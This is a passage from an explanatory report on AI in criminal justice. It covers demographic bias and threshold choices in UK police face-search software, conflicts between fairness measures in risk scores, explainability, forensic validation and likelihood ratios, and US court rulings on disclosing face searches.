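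### Three meanings of "equitable"

The National Physical Laboratory considers a system equitable if it meets one of three conditions:

1. Performance does not vary between demographic groups.
2. Performance varies, but the variation is not statistically significant.
3. Performance varies, but the variation is inconsequential for the people concerned in operational use.

At a threshold of 0.90, the Cognitec software meets the first condition for false positives, because it produces none. It fails the condition for true positives at that threshold, since the differences between White, Asian and Black people are all statistically significant. Simply calling the software "equitable" would hide this, so a supplier who uses the word should say which error rate and threshold it refers to.

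The second condition depends heavily on how many people took part in the test. At 0.85, the false positive rate was 1.2% for Black women and zero for White women, but the laboratory considered the variation at that setting too small to assess as significant. The same difference might well have been significant with ten times as many volunteers. At 0.90, the correct identification rate was 90.1% for Black women and 83.0% for Black men, a difference that narrowly missed significance, with a p-value of 0.051 against the conventional cut-off of 0.05. A small test makes a system look fairer under this definition, so suppliers have a reason to keep their tests small.

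The third condition comes closest to what people care about, but it is also the hardest to check because it depends on what officers do with a wrong candidate. The laboratory tested only the software, not the operators who are supposed to reject bad matches. So evidence that a difference is inconsequential has to come from police records of what happened to the people on candidate lists.

The test has other limits that make its figures a poor forecast of errors in real cases. The volunteers' faces were large and mostly clear, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, whereas a still from a shop camera may show a small face from above. The test database held less than a hundredth as many images as the national one. It also had equal numbers of pictures from each group, but real custody photographs are mostly of White men. Only 24 volunteers were of mixed or other ethnicity, and the laboratory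 published no separate rates for them. The test is convincing evidence that the software treats groups differently under good conditions, but a force cannot use it to estimate how many people the software wrongly suggests each month.

### The threshold that police raised and lowered again

Police leaders learned about the bias more than a year before the public did. The Home Office had commissioned the testing in winter 2023, alongside work to increase the number of face searches. In September 2024, according to Wilding and Boffey, police chiefs were told that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches when a probe image showed a woman, a Black person or someone aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC) ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias. Forces complained, and the following month police leaders reversed the decision.

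The complaint was that the higher threshold produced fewer leads. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces run around 25,000 searches of the database a month, so about 3,500 would return a possible match instead of 14,000. In its documents, the NPCC acknowledged that the change reduced the impact of bias by race, age and gender, but also recorded that "a once effective tactic" had become one of limited benefit.

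The police have a reasonable argument for the lower setting. A candidate list is only a lead, which an operator and an investigating officer are supposed to check before anyone acts on it. If they check it well, a wrong candidate takes a few minutes to rule out, while a missed match may leave a rapist free. According to the NPCC documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database as of November 2025.

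Pete Fussey, who once independently reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, asked in reply whether the technology "only becomes useful if users accept racial and gender biases". He called convenience a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights and pointed out that wrong matches also waste police time. The lack of reported arrests does not show that nobody was harmed, because, as Wilding and Boffey note, it is unknown how many people officers questioned after a wrong match. According to CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software, police inspectors later found that forces did not always record their use of the facial recognition software. In the United States, where records of such cases are better known, the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests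 by March 2026, mostly of Black people.

Neither side appears to have published the most important number, how many of the lost results were correct. We can estimate it roughly from the laboratory's rates if we assume that the threshold rose from 0.80 to 0.90 and that the results still returned at 0.90, from 14% of searches, were all correct. About 15% of searches would then be for people in the database, and the police would have lost about one correct result per 100 searches at the higher threshold. The other 41 results lost per 100 searches would have contained only wrong people. On those assumptions, the police lost very little by raising the threshold and should have kept it there.

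But the assumptions favour the critics. Correct matches score lower when the image is blurred, so in real cases the stricter setting probably discarded many more of them. The NPCC could have checked this by taking a few hundred solved cases in which other evidence had identified the person, and rerunning the original images at both settings. If the stricter setting still returned most of the correct matches, the forces' complaint would have been mainly about losing false leads. The case for a compromise would be much stronger if that setting discarded half of the correct matches.

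As a compromise, the police could make the higher threshold the default and let a supervisor authorise a lower one for serious crimes, with a second operator checking the results. Alternatively, they could set a separate threshold for each group. In the laboratory's test, a threshold of 0.85 for Black women would have produced 12 false positives per 1,000 and still found 980 of every 1,000 who were in the database. But somebody would have to decide the race and sex of the person in every blurred still, and the police would be deliberately treating people differently by race, which raises problems in equality law. A higher threshold for everyone is simpler and protects innocent people in every group.

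The Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold forces now use. The Home Office says that the operational setting finds over 99% of people who are in the database, which suggests a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, because only those thresholds did so in the laboratory's results. CaraComp, citing the police inspectorate, reports that 74% of the 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026 returned at least one possible match. If that figure counts the same kind of search as the 56% and 14%, forces were not using a setting close to the stricter one. The Home Office describes the bias as occurring "in a limited set of circumstances", but "limited" seems the wrong word if those circumstances include the ordinary setting and a probe image of a Black woman.

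The ICO learned of the bias in late November 2025, about 14 months after the police chiefs did. Emily Keaney, its deputy commissioner, called this "disappointing" in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), because the regulator had been in regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. William Webster, the biometrics commissioner, said that meaningful oversight requires the timely publication of research. He is right. Police leaders weighed a measured reduction in bias against a measured loss of leads when they decided to lower the threshold, and the delay meant that nobody outside policing had a chance to question how they weighed the two.

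### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office has bought a different algorithm, IDEMIA's MBSS, for a new national face-matching service. It chose the product in an open competition and had the National Physical Laboratory test it. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of that test, the algorithm can search with high accuracy at settings where performance does not vary significantly between demographic groups.

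The new algorithm does not seem to be in national use yet. In December 2025 the Home Office planned to begin operational testing early in 2026. According to Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2026), an MP asked in March 2026 when forces would receive the algorithm, and the minister, Sarah Jones, began her answer by describing the inspectorate's forthcoming review of retrospective searches. The inspectors reported in November 2026 that the algorithm police were using was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, which suggests that the inspectors had examined the old one. By early December 2026 the Home Office had apparently not announced a national launch.

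A better algorithm will help, but its fairness will depend on its threshold setting. The new software is said to have fair settings, but police may not use them. Police leaders had already moved the old software to a setting with much less bias and then moved it back. The Home Office says it will base the initial settings on the laboratory's evidence, but that policing can consider later changes "as a matter of operational policy". If forces again complain about a lack of leads, the NPCC could make the same decision as in 2024. A sensible safeguard would be to publish the threshold and each group's error rates at that threshold, and to require a new test and notice to the ICO before anyone lowers the threshold.

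Outsiders cannot yet check whether the plans include anything like this. The Home Office refused a request for the data protection impact assessments on the matching project. In *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2025), the ICO decided that the department could withhold them because they concerned policy it was still forming.

The police might also have reduced the bias sooner with an ordinary software upgrade. Biometric Update reports that the national database ran version 5.5 of Cognitec's software when the current version was 5.9. Cognitec says that upgrades since 5.5 have significantly reduced bias. The laboratory could have tested the supplier's claim fairly easily, because it already had the photographs and the method.

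### Two kinds of fairness in risk scores

People mostly agree on what counts as an error in a face search, but they disagree about how many errors to accept. Offender risk scores create a harder problem because two reasonable definitions of fairness usually conflict.

In a hypothetical example, a tool rates each person in two groups of 100 as high or low risk. In group A, 40 people go on to reoffend, compared with 30 in group B.

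| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high risk | 50, of whom 30 reoffend (60%) | 25, of whom 15 reoffend (60%) |
| Rated low risk | 50, of whom 10 reoffend (20%) | 75, of whom 15 reoffend (20%) |
| People who did not reoffend but were rated high | 20 of 60 (33%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |
| People who reoffended but were rated low | 10 of 40 (25%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

The tool is equally calibrated, which means that a rating implies the same chance of reoffending in both groups. In each group, 60% of the people rated "high risk" can be expected to reoffend. But the error rates are unequal. Among people who do not reoffend, those in group A are more than twice as likely as those in group B to be wrongly rated high risk.

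The developer could adjust the tool until the error rates are equal. Suppose it then rates 60% of the people who reoffend and 20% of those who don't as high risk, in both groups. In group A that is 24 reoffenders and 12 others, so 67% of the people rated high risk reoffend. In group B it is 18 reoffenders and 14 others, so only 56% do. A high-risk rating now means a lower chance of reoffending in group B than in group A, so an officer who treats it the same way in both groups will be too hard on people in group B.

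The conflict follows from arithmetic, not careless design. For people rated high risk, the odds of reoffending equal the odds for their whole group, multiplied by the share of reoffenders rated high and divided by the share of non-reoffenders rated high. In the adjusted tool, this multiplies both groups' odds by 60% divided by 20%, or 3. Group A starts with odds of 40 to 60 and ends with 2 to 1, while group B starts with 30 to 70 and ends with about 1.3 to 1. If the groups reoffend at different rates and the tool's error rates are equal, the final odds must differ unless the tool never wrongly rates anyone as high risk, and real tools are nowhere near that accurate.

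Defenders of calibration argue that an officer needs to know what a score means. They add that equalising the errors can require a different cut-off for each group, so that two people with the same estimated risk are treated differently because of their ethnicity. People who prefer equal error rates take the position of someone who has done nothing further wrong. That person gains nothing from knowing that the scores are calibrated, and in group A has a one in three chance of being treated as dangerous.

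Which argument is stronger depends on what the police do with a high rating. If it leads to unannounced visits and closer supervision, a wrongly high rating harms the person, and unequal false positives are a good reason not to use the tool. If it leads to an offer of help with housing or work, a wrongly high rating does much less harm, and the person wrongly rated low may be the one who misses out on help. The risk owner should therefore choose the fairness measure for each use and record the choice before seeing the results, so that the supplier cannot report whichever measure its product passes.

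### Arrests as a measure of crime

These calculations all depend on knowing who reoffended, but the police know only who was caught. For example, two districts might each have 100 former offenders, of whom 30 reoffend. If officers patrol the first district heavily and arrest 20 of the 30, but arrest only 10 in the second, the records will show reoffending rates of 20% and 10%, even though the true rate is 30% in both.

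A tool trained on these records will rate people in the first district as about twice as risky. It will still pass a calibration test, because the testers compare its predictions with the same arrests. The measured error rates will also be wrong, because if the tool correctly rates someone in the second district as high risk and the police never catch him, the testers will count him as a false positive. The difference in base rates that made the two kinds of fairness conflict may partly result from where officers spent their time.

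The tool can then make the records worse. A high rating brings closer supervision, which uncovers more offences and broken conditions, and these go into the data for the tool's next version.

Removing ethnicity from the inputs does little to stop this, since postcodes and past arrests carry much of the same information. Dropping data that mainly reflects officers' choices, such as stop-and-search records, helps more, but the outcome the tool predicts still depends on who gets arrested. A developer can reduce the problem by predicting offences that victims usually report, such as burglary, instead of offences that police mostly find by looking, such as drug possession. A force can also compare its arrest figures with victim surveys for the same districts. If the surveys show similar levels of crime across districts but the arrest figures differ, the force should not use arrests to rank the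 people who live there.

Police activity shapes the face database in the same way, because its photographs come from arrests. In the National Physical Laboratory's calculation, Black people make up 4% of the population of England and Wales, according to census figures, but almost 10% of arrests. A Black person who has committed no crime is therefore more likely than a White person to have a photograph in the database. Even an algorithm with identical error rates for every group would put innocent Black people on candidate lists more often than their share of the population would predict.

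## Explainability: what investigators, courts and defendants need to know

An innocent man on a candidate list can defend himself only if he learns that the police ran a search and can find out how reliable it was. Officers, experts and judges also need to understand the search, but for different purposes. "Explainable" can refer to how a model works in general, why it gave a particular output, how often it errs, or how people used its output in the case. INTERPOL and UNICRI cover error rates and records under principles other than explainability, though a defendant may need that information more than what their definition of explainability includes.

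| | How the model works | Why it gave this output | How often it errs | How people used the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator | What the tool is for and when not to use it | Enough to notice an obvious mistake | The error rate for material like this | What to record and pass to the prosecutor |
| Expert witness | The method and its assumptions, in enough detail to defend them | Which data and assumptions drove the result | The full test results, including failures | Every step from sample to report |
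| Judge | Whether the method is sound | Whether the expert applied it properly | Whether the tests resembled the conditions in the case | Whether the output is a lead or evidence |
| Defendant | The tool's name and version, and more if he disputes the method | Reasons specific enough to dispute | The error rate, including for people like him | The whole search, including the other candidates |

For an officer deciding whether to visit a suspect, knowing that the software often fails on stills this blurred is much more useful than a diagram of its neural network. The expert witness needs the most detail, because she has to answer questions about all of it in court. What a defendant needs depends on his defence. If he says the software confused him with somebody else, the list of other candidates is probably more useful to him than the source code.

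### Interpretable models and heat maps

Suppose prosecutors have a video of a man threatening a witness, and he says it is fake. An examiner could test it with an interpretable model, one whose steps a person can follow from input to output. Lorch, Scheler and Riess (2022), in *Compliance Challenges in Forensic Image Analysis Under the Artificial Intelligence Act*, describe deepfake detectors of this kind, which use a simple classifier and features designed by people. For example, the examiner might measure whether the image noise on the face matches the noise in the background. The classifier would then find the videos with the most similar measurements among those already known to be real or fake, and label this one a fake if most of them are fakes. An expert for the other side can repeat the measurement and look at the same videos.

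A neural network learns its own features from examples, and nobody can tell why it produced an output by reading the millions of numbers inside it. Developers therefore add an explanation afterwards. One common kind, feature attribution, estimates how much each part of the input contributed to the output. When a detector gives a picture a "fake" score, for example, software can cover one small square at a time, record how far the score falls, and colour the squares that made the most difference, producing a heat map.

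Suppose the network gives the video a score of 0.94. The score drops to 0.60 when the software covers the man's left cheek and barely moves when it covers the wall behind him. The heat map shows only that the score depends on the cheek, not what the network detected there. The network may have detected a forgery, since pasting in a new face often leaves traces around the face's edges. But if the man has a skin condition, the network may be reacting to that instead, and the map could look the same. Lorch and colleagues cite early results in which detectors tended to misclassify people with skin diseases or very smooth faces.

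Covering a cheek with a grey square also creates a picture unlike any in the training data, so the score may fall because of the square itself. Some kinds of heat map barely depend on what the model has learned. Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the learned numbers in image networks with random ones and found that some popular methods still produced very similar maps. A heat map can still help a developer find a fault, for instance if it highlights a television channel's logo, but an examiner should not present one in court as the reason for a result.

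Lorch and colleagues report that interpretable detectors work well when the traces of forgery are strong, but that neural networks do better when resizing and compression have weakened the traces. This is a serious weakness of interpretable detectors, because much of the video that police collect has been through a messaging app, which usually compresses it. Lorch and colleagues also suggest detectors that output a measure of their uncertainty, so that an examiner knows when to disregard a result.

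### Garrett and Rudin's argument

Brandon Garrett, a law professor, and Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argue in *Interpretable Algorithmic Forensics* (2023) and *The Right to a Glass Box* (2024) that agencies can have models that are both accurate and understandable, though many people assume they must choose. They point to research in which interpretable models match or beat opaque ones, and argue that opaque models do particularly badly in criminal justice, where data is full of errors and conditions vary from case to case. Suppose a clerk enters five past arrests for a man who has two. If the risk tool is a short list of points, the man can see that he received points for three arrests that never happened, whereas an opaque tool would show him only a high score.

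Garrett and Rudin argue that defendants have rights to due process and to challenge the evidence against them, and that the government cannot justify limiting those rights by citing an accuracy advantage that may not exist. They would therefore require the government to justify any use of an opaque model in a criminal case.

*From Understanding to Justifying* (Durán et al., 2024) defends computational reliabilism, the view that an expert may rely on an opaque system if there is good evidence that it reliably gives correct results, such as thorough testing and a sound development process. Courts already hear from fingerprint examiners, although nobody can inspect the workings of an examiner's brain. An interpretable model can also be wrong, and a jury that can follow its steps may trust it too much.

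Garrett and Rudin have the better argument about risk scores, which use tables of records with a modest number of meaningful entries. Their case is weaker for faces and compressed video, where the useful information is spread over thousands of pixels. A police force could reasonably follow both views by asking suppliers to show that no interpretable model performs about as well, and by refusing any model without good test results, even an interpretable one.

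### What validation involves

Forensic laboratories call this testing "validation", meaning documented evidence that a method performs well enough for its intended use. The Forensic Science Regulator's statutory code requires validation in England and Wales. *Reliability and Admissibility of AI-Generated Forensic Evidence in Criminal Trials* (Singh and Devi, 2026) adds that laboratories must keep technical records that would let another competent practitioner reproduce the work.

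The laboratory first writes down what the users need and what counts as a pass. It then runs the method on samples with known answers, including difficult ones, compares the results with the criteria, and reports where the method stops working. A developer's tests are not enough, because the laboratory has to show that the method works with its own staff and equipment. If it tested DNA software only on mixtures from two or three people, it has no basis for using the software on a mixture from five.

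If software makes no errors on 300 test samples, its true error rate could still be about 1%, because software with that error rate would make no errors on 300 samples about one time in 20. An expert who tells a jury that the error rate is zero is therefore claiming more than the test supports.

Human methods need the same scrutiny. On 29 June 2026 the New Jersey Supreme Court ordered a hearing on whether the fingerprint evidence from a burglary trial met the state's admissibility standards, according to Mealey's *Hearing On Admissibility Of Fingerprint Evidence Ordered By N.J. Supreme Court* (2026).

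### The likelihood ratio

Validation also lets a laboratory turn a raw similarity score into a statement about the strength of evidence. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = probability of the evidence if the prosecution is right ÷ probability of the evidence if the defence is right

Suppose a laboratory tests face-comparison software on pairs of clear photographs. Of 1,000 pairs that show the same man, 200 score between 0.90 and 0.92. Of 1,000,000 pairs that show two different men, 20 do. A score in this range is therefore 10,000 times as likely when the photographs show the same man (a probability of 0.2) as when they show different men (0.00002). This figure of 10,000 is called the likelihood ratio.

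To work out the odds that the suspect is the robber, we multiply the odds before the comparison by the likelihood ratio, which here is 10,000. If 50,000 men could have robbed the shop and nothing else points to the suspect, the odds start at 1 to 49,999 and end at about 1 to 5, a probability of about 17%. If other evidence has already narrowed the field to 11 equally likely suspects, the odds start at 1 to 10 and end at 1,000 to 1, a probability of 99.9%. Treating the ratio itself as the odds of guilt, here 10,000 to 1, is called the prosecutor's fallacy. It is especially dangerous after a face search, because the police may have no other evidence against the man the software found.

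The ratio of 10,000 applies only to clear photographs. For a blurred still from a shop camera, the laboratory would need a separate test with similar stills, and the ratio would probably be much lower.

A laboratory can also test whether a program overstates its ratios. If the ratios are accurate, comparing different people should produce a ratio of 10,000 or more at most once in 10,000 comparisons. Very large ratios are hard to check this way, because testing a claimed ratio of 10 million would take tens of millions of comparisons. Laboratories can manage that many only by comparing their test samples with simulated people.

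### Two DNA programs, two answers

Probabilistic genotyping software reports its results as likelihood ratios. A swab from a gun, for example, may contain DNA from three people in unequal amounts, some too small to detect reliably. The software tries many combinations of genetic profiles, calculates how well each would explain the measurements, and compares those that include the suspect's profile with those that don't.

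In *Uncertainty in Probabilistic Genotyping of Low Template DNA*, William Thompson (2023) examined a US federal case in which analysts ran the same DNA evidence through two widely used programs, STRmix and TrueAllele. Both favoured the conclusion that the defendant had not contributed DNA to the sample, but STRmix gave a likelihood ratio of 24, while TrueAllele gave one between 1.2 million and 16.7 million, depending on the population used for comparison. A juror might see the first figure as modest support for the defence and the second as close to proof.

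Thompson traced the difference to the programs' modelling choices, including how strong a signal had to be before the software treated it as DNA and how much of the sample it attributed to each person. He also criticised an ad hoc procedure that TrueAllele used at some locations in the DNA. Small differences grow quickly because the software multiplies the ratios from different locations. If two programs differed by a factor of 1.72 at each of 20 locations, their final answers would differ by a factor of about 50,000, which is roughly the ratio between 1.2 million and 24.

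Validation cannot fully settle which program was right. A laboratory knows who contributed to its test samples, but it has no correct likelihood ratio to check the programs against. Both programs could usually favour the right conclusion and still disagree widely about how strongly the evidence supports it. The expert should therefore disclose the main assumptions and show how much changing them alters the ratio. If analysts ran a second program, the defence should receive that result too, because otherwise prosecutors could choose whichever number helped them more.

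### Source code and *State v. Pickett*

In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court considered whether a defendant could examine TrueAllele's source code before a hearing on the software's reliability. TrueAllele had about 170,000 lines of code, which its maker estimated would take a reviewer eight and a half years to read. The company argued that validation studies were a better test and that disclosure would expose its trade secrets.

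The court nevertheless ordered access under a protective order, which limits who can see the material and what they can do with it. Justice Fasciale (2026) summarises the resulting test in *State v. Tybear Miles*. Whoever wants to keep the information secret must first show good cause. The defendant must then show a "particularized need" for the information. The judge considers whether the request has a rational basis, including any expert support; how specific the request is; how the court could protect the company's intellectual property; and anything else relevant.

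Reviewers have found faults in other DNA programs that earlier testing had missed. Defence experts who examined the code of New York City's own program found an undisclosed function that discarded some data. In Queensland, Australia, a coding error in STRmix affected results in 60 criminal cases. Validation measures how a program performs on the samples that testers chose, so it can easily miss a fault that appears only with an unusual mixture. Reading the code can reveal such a fault but not how often the program gets real mixtures wrong. For most defendants, a working copy of the program would be more useful and cheaper to examine, because an expert could change one assumption at a time and see how the likelihood ratio changes.

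### Disclosure of face searches

*Pickett* concerned evidence that prosecutors wanted to use at trial, but police usually treat a face search as a lead. *State v. Arteaga* shows the weakness of prosecutors' argument that they need not explain a lead the jury will never hear about.

On the day after Thanksgiving in 2019, a gunman robbed a shop in West New York, New Jersey, hit an employee with his pistol and took $8,950, according to Route Fifty's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency to cops' use* (2024). A state intelligence centre ran a face search and found no match. Police then sent the raw footage to the New York Police Department, where a detective captured a still, ran another search and offered Francisco Arteaga as a possible match. Officers then showed two eyewitnesses his photograph among five others, and both identified him, according to the New Jersey Courts' summary.

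The jury would hear about the eyewitnesses, but the search had determined whose face they were shown. An innocent man the software picked may well look more like the robber than the other five men do, so an honest witness could easily choose him. The defence cannot properly challenge the identification without knowing about the search.

Arteaga asked for 13 items, including the source code, error rates, original and edited probe images, complete candidate list and the analyst's qualifications. The trial judge refused, but the appeals court reversed that decision in June 2023 in an opinion by Judge Mawla (2023). The court reasoned that nobody could tell whether the information would help the defence until the defence had seen it, and that Arteaga needed "the tools to impeach the State's case" (quoted by the New Jersey State Bar Foundation). The NACDL, an association of defence lawyers that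 had supported Arteaga in the case, calls this the first appellate ruling to apply the *Brady* rule to such information in its *New Jersey v. Arteaga Appellate Decision*. That rule, from a 1963 US Supreme Court case, requires prosecutors to disclose material evidence that favours the defendant.

The New Jersey Supreme Court narrowed the ruling in *Miles* on 24 June 2026. After a fatal shooting in Jersey City, an informant who had not seen the crime watched footage recorded two blocks away and gave police the Instagram username of a man he knew as "Fat Daddy". An officer ran the man's profile picture through face-search software and reported "a positive match" for Tybear Miles. Prosecutors later handed over four pages of results, apparently from two searches. Miles ranked eighth out of ten in one search, and pictures of him filled the first five places in the other. The state police said they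 had no record of any search in the case.

Miles's lawyer asked for the same 13 items as Arteaga, and the trial judge ordered all of them. Prosecutors appealed, arguing that what the informant said would have led officers to Miles anyway. The state's police chiefs (NJSACOP, 2025) said in a brief that the search had played only a minimal role. Lerer (2025), in *Amicus Curiae Brief of the Public Defender*, replied that a trial could not be fair without any information about the technology.

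The Supreme Court unanimously rejected a fixed checklist but ordered two kinds of disclosure. Prosecutors must identify the tool and disclose its maker, version, known performance, database and operator. They must also show how police used it by disclosing the original picture, any edited copies and the photographs returned as matches. The court said the defence could use this information to question the identifications, criticise the investigation or point to another suspect. It reversed the order for source code because the trial judge had not applied the *Pickett* test. Miles's lawyer had told the court he did not know whether the code would help, and the defence can ask again if it finds a need for it.

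The court said that the basic information would be the minimum "in most cases". EPIC's *New Jersey Court Rules State Must Disclose Facial Recognition Use* (2026) presents the ruling more broadly, as a duty to disclose any use of facial recognition in a criminal case. The decision is binding only in New Jersey, but it is a good model for other courts. A defendant who learns that he ranked eighth does not need to read code to ask why the officer wrote "positive match".

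### Proposed Rule 707

Even after disclosure to the defence, a judge must decide whether a jury may hear an AI output as evidence. In US federal courts, Rule 702 requires an expert to use sufficient data and reliable methods and to apply those methods reliably to the case. These requirements also cover any AI the expert relies on, but they do not clearly cover AI output presented without an expert. Judge Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, gives the example of a face-search result presented by a witness who merely "pressed the button" and does not know how the system works.

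The committee that Furman chairs proposed Rule 707 to close this gap by applying Rule 702's standards to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert. It voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the draft for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Many commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. Some saw no need for the rule yet, while the American Civil Liberties Union and others said that AI evidence was already reaching criminal courts without experts.

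Critics also feared the rule would encourage lawyers to do without experts. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

In May 2026 the committee postponed a decision but favored a revised draft that covers only "artificial intelligence". Under that draft, the party offering the evidence would have to give the other side reasonable notice and would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof instead. A judge could use this exception to admit output from a tool with excellent independent test results, but the defendant would then have nobody to cross-examine about how the tool performed in his case.

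Rule 707 is not in force, and as of early December 2026 the committee does not appear to have approved the revised draft. It scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule is needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project.

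As an alternative, Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, has proposed extending the definition of hearsay to statements by AI, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026). Hearsay rules generally bar a witness from repeating what an absent person said, so under Bellin's proposal an officer could not simply testify that ChatGPT had named the defendant as the culprit. Existing exceptions would still let in some AI statements. The committee doubts that hearsay law fits, since its usual remedy is to cross-examine the speaker and nobody can cross-examine a program.

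Neither proposal would have helped Miles much, because admissibility rules control what a jury hears and prosecutors did not plan to use the face search at trial. A defendant whom police found through an undisclosed search needs a rule on disclosure.

### Secrecy and the right to challenge evidence

Software companies have a real interest in secrecy because competitors could copy their code. A firm that expects courts to publish its work may also stop selling to police. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, even though its maker would not reveal how the tool weighed the factors. Singh and Devi note that the court also warned judges not to base a decision on the score alone. This warning offers limited protection, because neither the judge nor the defendant can tell how much weight the score deserves.

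Protective orders meet most of the companies' concerns. They let a defence expert examine code on a secure computer but not copy or publish it. A company that rejects these terms can keep its secret by not selling software for use in criminal cases, whereas a defendant cannot avoid the trial and may spend years in prison if the software is wrong.

Police have their own reasons for confidentiality, since details of a covert operation could endanger an informant and offenders might learn how to avoid a search. These reasons can justify withholding particular facts after a judge has reviewed them privately. They rarely justify hiding the software's name, the probe image or the defendant's rank, which would be of little help to an offender. In *Miles*, New Jersey's attorney general accepted that prosecutors should disclose basic information about how police used the search, and objected mainly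 to disclosing its inner workings.

The candidate list is harder to disclose, because it may show nine other men who have nothing to do with the crime. The defence needs the list in case one of them is the culprit, but the men have a right to privacy. A court could let the defence lawyer and expert see the photographs but forbid them to share the photographs, even with the defendant, without permission.

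Sometimes prosecutors cannot produce the information because another agency ran the search or nobody kept the results. In *Miles*, the Supreme Court left the remedy to the trial judge. If the missing records concern only the software's version number, telling the jury about the gap may be enough. If nobody can show which picture the police searched with or who else the search returned, the judge should consider excluding any eyewitness identification that followed from the search.

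## Human review of AI output in investigations

When police show a witness a photograph found by a face search, the identification is only as reliable as the checks people made beforehand. Nearly every framework relies on these checks. The Home Office expects a trained operator to compare the faces by eye. The International Association of Chiefs of Police calls a result "a strong clue, and nothing more" in guidance quoted by the ACLU, the American civil liberties group. The guidance also says police must corroborate the clue with other facts before they treat the person as identified. Most American police policies on facial recognition include this rule, but officers often break it.

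### Four checks before an arrest

A careful force would put four checks between the software and an arrest.

| Check | What the person does | What it should catch |
|---|---|---|
| Trained examiner | Decides whether the image is good enough to search, then compares the faces feature by feature | Useless images, and lookalikes who differ in a visible detail such as a scar |
| Second reviewer | Repeats the comparison without knowing the first examiner's answer | The first examiner's mistakes |
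| Investigating officer | Compares the candidate with the known facts of the case | People who were in prison, at work or far away |
| Corroboration | Looks for evidence of involvement that doesn't depend on the person's face | Innocent people who look almost exactly like the offender |

Human review begins before the search, when an examiner checks whether the image is good enough to use. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed for a Florida man named Robert Dillon, cites guidance from an American forensic standards body that face-search systems typically work better with 64 to 128 pixels between the eyes and may need more in poor conditions. An examiner who rejects a still with 20 pixels between the eyes spares everyone in the database a pointless search.

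### Why the top candidate is often wrong

Even good facial recognition software usually ranks the wrong person first if most of the people the police are looking for are not in the database. Suppose a force runs 1,000 searches with blurred stills, and the offender is in the database in only 300 of them. The software ranks him first in 240 of those searches. In the other 760 searches, the top candidate is innocent.

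Suppose a match threshold leaves 510 searches with a candidate, and the top candidate is the offender in 210 of them. Suppose also that a good examiner accepts 90% of the right candidates and rejects 70% of the wrong ones, and that a second examiner is equally accurate.

| Stage | Right person | Wrong person | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top candidates, no threshold | 240 | 760 | 24% |
| Top candidates above the threshold | 210 | 300 | 41% |
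| Accepted by the first examiner | 189 | 90 | 68% |
| Accepted by both examiners | 170 | 27 | 86% |

If officers arrested everyone who passed both examiners, about one in seven would be innocent. The true share would probably be higher, because the wrong candidates who fool the first examiner are the closest lookalikes and will often fool the second. If the second examiner sees the first one's answer and agrees with it, the share stays at 68%.

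The result depends heavily on how often the offender is in the database. If he were there in 900 of the 1,000 searches, the same software would put the right person first 72% of the time, even with no threshold. An examiner can't tell from one candidate list which situation applies, so the investigating officer needs other evidence.

### Why a lineup mostly repeats the match

Officers often look for that evidence by showing a witness a photo lineup, as they did in Francisco Arteaga's case. The software had already picked a man who resembled the offender. The police add to the problem by choosing the other faces to resemble the candidate rather than the offender.

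The likelihood ratio shows how little such an identification can add. Suppose a witness picks the real offender 60% of the time. If police suspected an innocent man for an unrelated reason, such as a tip, the witness might pick him 10% of the time, so an identification would multiply the odds of guilt by 6. The witness might pick an innocent lookalike 50% of the time, which gives a ratio of only 1.2. For a candidate accepted by one examiner in the example above, a ratio of 6 would raise the probability of guilt from 68% to 93%, while a ratio of 1.2 would raise it to 72%.

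Useful corroboration of a face match comes from evidence that doesn't depend on the candidate's appearance, such as a payment record, a fingerprint, the location of a phone, or stolen goods in the candidate's home. A resemblance that fools one witness can also fool a second, or an officer who compares the candidate's driving licence photograph with the still. According to the ACLU's complaint, witnesses chose the wrong person from a police photo lineup in more than half of the 15 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States that followed a false face match.

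### Experiments on automation bias

People also tend to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking, which psychologists call automation bias. *The Impact of Human–Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science* (Dror et al., 2012) reports the best experiment on this with working professionals. The researchers slipped 3,680 computer-generated lists, each with 15 candidate prints, into the normal casework of 23 fingerprint examiners and varied the position of the true match. Examiners were more likely to miss the match in some positions than in others. They were also more likely to make a false identification near the top of the list, even when the correct print was further down.

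John Howard and colleagues (2020) found a similar effect with faces in *Human-Algorithm Teaming in Face Recognition*. They asked 376 volunteers to rate how likely it was that two photographs showed the same person. Some volunteers first saw a decision, "same" or "different", that supposedly came from a computer or another person. These labels didn't change how well volunteers could tell matching pairs from non-matching ones, but they shifted ratings by a full step on the scale, with volunteers more likely to answer "same" after seeing that label. The label's supposed source made no difference, although the volunteers said they trusted people less than computers.

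Howard's volunteers still looked at the faces, but they had changed how much resemblance they required before calling two a match. This helps explain why telling reviewers to concentrate may not be enough.

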